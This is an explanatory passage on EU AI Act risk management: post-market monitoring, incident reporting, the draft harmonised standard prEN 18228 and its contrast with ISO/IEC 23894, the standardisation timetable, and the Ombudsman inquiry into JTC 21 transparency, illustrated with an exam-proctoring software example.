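Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider check that the system still complies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* sets out. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. The EU's Digital Omnibus dropped the proposed binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 9 starts to apply to Annex III systems.

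The exam company would need to collect the results of appeals as well as reviews. Of the 200 honest pupils whom its software flags, reviewers clear 180. If the company counts only the cleared flags as errors, it sees an error rate of 0.9% among the 20,000 honest pupils, although the true rate is 1%. The other 20 look like cheats in its data unless they appeal successfully. Schools that skip the review report no errors, so the software appears to make no mistakes in the schools where it does the most harm. The company should therefore treat a school that never clears anyone as a warning sign.

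When monitoring reveals a new risk, the provider evaluates it under paragraph 2(c), which can lead to new measures and tests. If the risk arises in intended use, it is now a known risk, so the provider has to include it under point (a) in the next review. The duty to adopt measures then clearly covers it.

### Updates, learning systems and serious incidents

Levy and Perl would require a new test against the same limit after every material update. Bisconti and Galisai point out that repeated full evaluations can be too expensive, and suggest that providers decide in advance which changes trigger one. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a new model from the exam company's supplier raised the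 rate of wrongful flags from 0.5% to 1.5%, the change would probably qualify. Smaller updates need no new assessment, but the Article 9 process still covers them.

Some systems continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications, so monitoring has to catch any that go wrong. *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of such systems. Article 15 also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later ones. If the exam software learned from schools' decisions, schools that treated its flags as proof would confirm its mistakes and lead it to make more.

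Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory accusations could qualify. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, lists the deadlines as 15 days by default, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for widespread or particularly severe incidents. Providers under the AI Office's supervision report to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority. After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. For the exam company, that could mean withdrawing a version of the software and testing its replacement before schools use it.

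## The European standard prEN 18228 and its relation to ISO/IEC 23894

The European standard prEN 18228, "AI Risk Management", should supply some of the detail that Article 9 leaves out, such as a process for deciding which risks are acceptable. It is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates, and has no legal effect yet.

### From a Commission request to legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support EU law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, for AI standards. In 2025 it replaced this request with a new one, C(2025) 3871, to match the final Act. JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body in a public enquiry.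 The national bodies then normally vote formally on the draft.

The European Commission assesses the finished standard before it gains legal effect. According to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission will check that the standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests are reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product and its design rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion fits Article 9 badly because the article regulates a process inside the company. The draft has a clause on staff competence, so the Commission will have to apply the criterion flexibly or object.

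If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal of the EU. If a provider then follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's 2025 request, this presumption of conformity can apply to any of Articles 9 to 15, and a provider can also rely on parts of a standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object after the standard is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

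Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. The company that sells exam software could comply with Article 9 through its own risk management process, but without a presumption of conformity, it would have to convince an authority that the process complies.

### Products that need the standard to avoid an outside assessor

Some manufacturers have less choice. Certain product laws in Section A of Annex I let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant product requirements. To use this option for a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 9 (Article 43(3), as amended in 2026). Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself under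 Article 41.

Suppose toy law would let a company do its own assessment of a toy robot with an AI safety component. The company still needs an outside assessor as long as there is no cited standard on risk management, even if it has applied cited standards on data, record-keeping and cybersecurity and manages the risks well by some other method. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

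The Commission cited EN 18286, JTC 21's standard on quality management, in October 2026. The citation does not help the toy company, because quality management falls under Article 17, in Section 3. Article 17 lists the Article 9 process as one part of a quality management system, so a company that follows EN 18286 still needs a method for managing risks.

### What the May 2026 draft contains

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers every stage of the Article 9 process:

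| Clause | Subject | Closest part of Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Criteria for acceptable residual risk, individually and overall | Paragraph 5 |
| 4.5, 4.6 | Risk management plan and file | Paragraph 1 |
| 6 | Risk analysis, including intended purpose, misuse and hazards | Paragraph 2(a), (b) |
| 7 | Risk evaluation | Paragraph 2(b) |
| 8 | Testing, including a test plan and real-world tests | Paragraphs 6 to 8 |
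| 9 | Order of risk controls, checks on them and residual risk | Paragraphs 2(d), 5 |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Paragraph 5 |
| 11 | Review of risk management | Paragraph 2 |
| 12 | Collecting and reviewing information before and after release | Paragraph 2(c) |

Under its scope clause, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The exam company would therefore have to set its criteria through a defined process rather than decide case by case. It would still decide for itself whether 1 wrongful accusation per 1,000 honest pupils is acceptable. It is hard to see how one standard could fix a single level for exam software, credit scoring and surgical robots.

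CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and an annex covers such evidence for acceptability criteria. Data can show how often schools skip reviewing flagged recordings and what happens to accused pupils, but they can't establish how many wrongful accusations are too many. A provider that sets a lenient criterion and meets it might satisfy the standard, although an authority could still argue that the criterion has no proper basis.

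The draft supports the broader reading of Article 9, under which providers must act on the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as estimate them. Its introduction describes acceptability criteria for the intended purpose and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". A note to the definition of real-world testing also treats the overall residual risk as covering both intended use and misuse. Introductions and notes do not bind providers as requirements do, but they indicate how JTC 21 understands the article.

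The draft also limits how advanced a provider's measures must be. Providers take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which CEN-CENELEC define as accepted good practice. This does not necessarily include experimental research. The exam company would have to consider a well-established way to reduce errors for pupils with disabilities, but it would not have to adopt a new experimental method.

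For risk analysis, the draft distinguishes hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. In the exam example, the hazard might be that the model treats unusual eye movements as suspicious. The scenario might be that the model flags a pupil with an eye condition and a hurried teacher skips the review. The pupil is then in a hazardous situation, and the harm is the wrongful accusation. Separating the steps helps a provider find more than one place to intervene, here the model and the review.

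In *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bilingual edition from the German standards body DIN, Annex C deals with fundamental rights, including who has a legal duty to respect them, how far each right extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference. These questions suit a right such as privacy better than a score for probability and severity does. However, the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance without adding requirements, so a provider could follow the standard and make little use of it. Another informative annex deals with ISO 31000, an international standard on general risk management. Annex ZA links the standard to the Act's requirements and so indicates which of them the presumption of conformity would cover.

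The only normative reference in prEN 18228 is prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A normative reference is a document whose content can count as part of the requirements of the standard that cites it, so a provider can't fully apply prEN 18228 until both drafts are complete.

### Why ISO/IEC 23894 is not enough

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 23894:2023, an international standard on managing AI risk. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, so it is a European standard, but not a harmonised one. The Commission has not cited it for the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 also only gives guidance (DIN, *Informationstechnik*, 2025), whereas prEN 18228 contains requirements that an assessor can check.

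More importantly, the two texts address risks to different parties. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are those of the organisation using the standard. prEN 18228 deals with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and covers damage to property or the environment only where this can affect them. CEN-CENELEC state in its scope that it is not intended for managing risk faced by organisations.

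A conventional company risk register might record the exam company's 20 wrongful accusations a year as a threat of lawsuits and lost contracts. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to share a risk, for example through insurance, or to retain it after an informed decision. Insurance could bring the company's expected loss down to a level it accepts, but it would not reduce the risk to the pupils, which is the risk Article 9 covers.

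ISO/IEC 23894 allows a company to make the protection of pupils one of its objectives, but the Act makes this protection mandatory. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, raised this difference in a 2024 brief on standards for the Act, and the Commission has requested standards that support the Act's protection of safety and rights. The Commission rejected a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a basis for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how that standard and the Act understand risk, and in the purpose of their management systems. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 23894, which also starts from the organisation's objectives.

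JTC 21 has instead drawn on product safety, particularly ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. CEN-CENELEC took their definition of the risk management file from it, and the clauses follow a similar order, from analysis and evaluation through control and overall residual risk to experience after release. The draft gives more prominence to acceptability criteria and testing, and adds the annex on fundamental rights. A manufacturer of medical devices will find most of the process familiar, but ISO 14971 is less helpful for harms such as discrimination.

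A company that already uses ISO/IEC 23894 can keep much of its work under prEN 18228, including its assignment of responsibilities, review schedule, records and list of AI-related causes of failure. It would have to recheck each entry in its risk register for who outside the company could be harmed. It would then need acceptability criteria for those harms, measures in the order Article 9 prescribes, a judgement on the overall residual risk, and tests against thresholds set in advance.

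### The timetable

JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 August 2025 set in the Commission's request. The enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*. In June the entry gave a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027. The Commission's request expires a month earlier, on 28 February 2027, so the plan appears to depend on an extension or on faster work.

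The comment period on prEN 18228 ended on 1 July in Sweden and 9 July in Finland, according to their standards bodies, SIS (2026) and SFS (2026). Germany's ran much later because DIN withdrew its English-only first edition, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and published a German and English edition (2026) on 11 September, taking comments until 11 November. DIN gives no reason for the change, but its *AI Risk Management* project page lists both editions as versions of the same prEN 18228:2026, so DIN probably added a translation without changing the content.

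CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on an AI standard is positive, the two bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so prEN 18228 may need one too.

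CEN-CENELEC put the Commission's average time to cite a standard at 0.7 years in 2026. Counting from 30 March 2027, that would mean citation around 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 9 starts to apply to Annex III systems. But if EN 18286 came out as forecast on 4 August 2026, the Commission cited it in less than three months. A similar pace would give providers about five months with a cited risk management standard before the duty begins. Makers of Annex I products, some of whom need the standard to avoid an outside assessor, have until August 2028.

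JTC 21 has missed the Commission's deadline, but it is working faster than average. CEN-CENELEC report an average of 6.1 years from request to citation, based on 2024 data. A citation in December 2027 would come just over four and a half years after the first AI request.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Critics objected to the arrangement before the Act was final. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights, a doubt that Fraser and Bello y Villarino share. A committee on AI has to consider, for instance, when software may interfere with a pupil's privacy, whereas one specifying the strength of a cable can rely mostly on measurements. The European Ombudsman acknowledges in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*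 that such work involves "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the matter to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests. By the group's count, which Euronews (2025) reported, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

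The European Commission replied with a different figure from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The two results may differ because of who answered, or because some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't resolve the difference, because the membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

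The Commission also defended the role of industry, arguing that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for prEN 18228, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. Consumer representatives sit in all the working groups. These are safeguards, but the Commission concedes that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process.

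The argument over secrecy depends on when a standard becomes law. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the rulings therefore do not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had left the question of such documents open.

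CEN and CENELEC replied, in an annex to the Commission's letter, that their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. They added that the enquiry is open to everyone, and that a website and a newsletter on the AI standards go beyond their usual practice. The enquiry would be a weaker safeguard if CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote. A disability organisation could point out a flaw in the risk management standard, and the Commission could still cite the version containing it.

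Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and suggested how it could do so. The headline of her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised the call for transparency.

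The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does little to answer the objection about legitimacy. That objection also needs some adjustment for prEN 18228, because JTC 21 has left each provider to decide how much harm to people's rights is acceptable, and the provider has a financial interest in the answer. Publishing the committee's minutes would show who favoured this approach, but the exam company would still set its own limit on wrongful accusations. A public body could set limits for particular uses through common specifications, which the Commission has so far chosen not to develop.

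The rules on standard-setting may change. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the Commission's proposal to replace the 2012 regulation with a new one. Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require the disclosure that the Ombudsman could only suggest.
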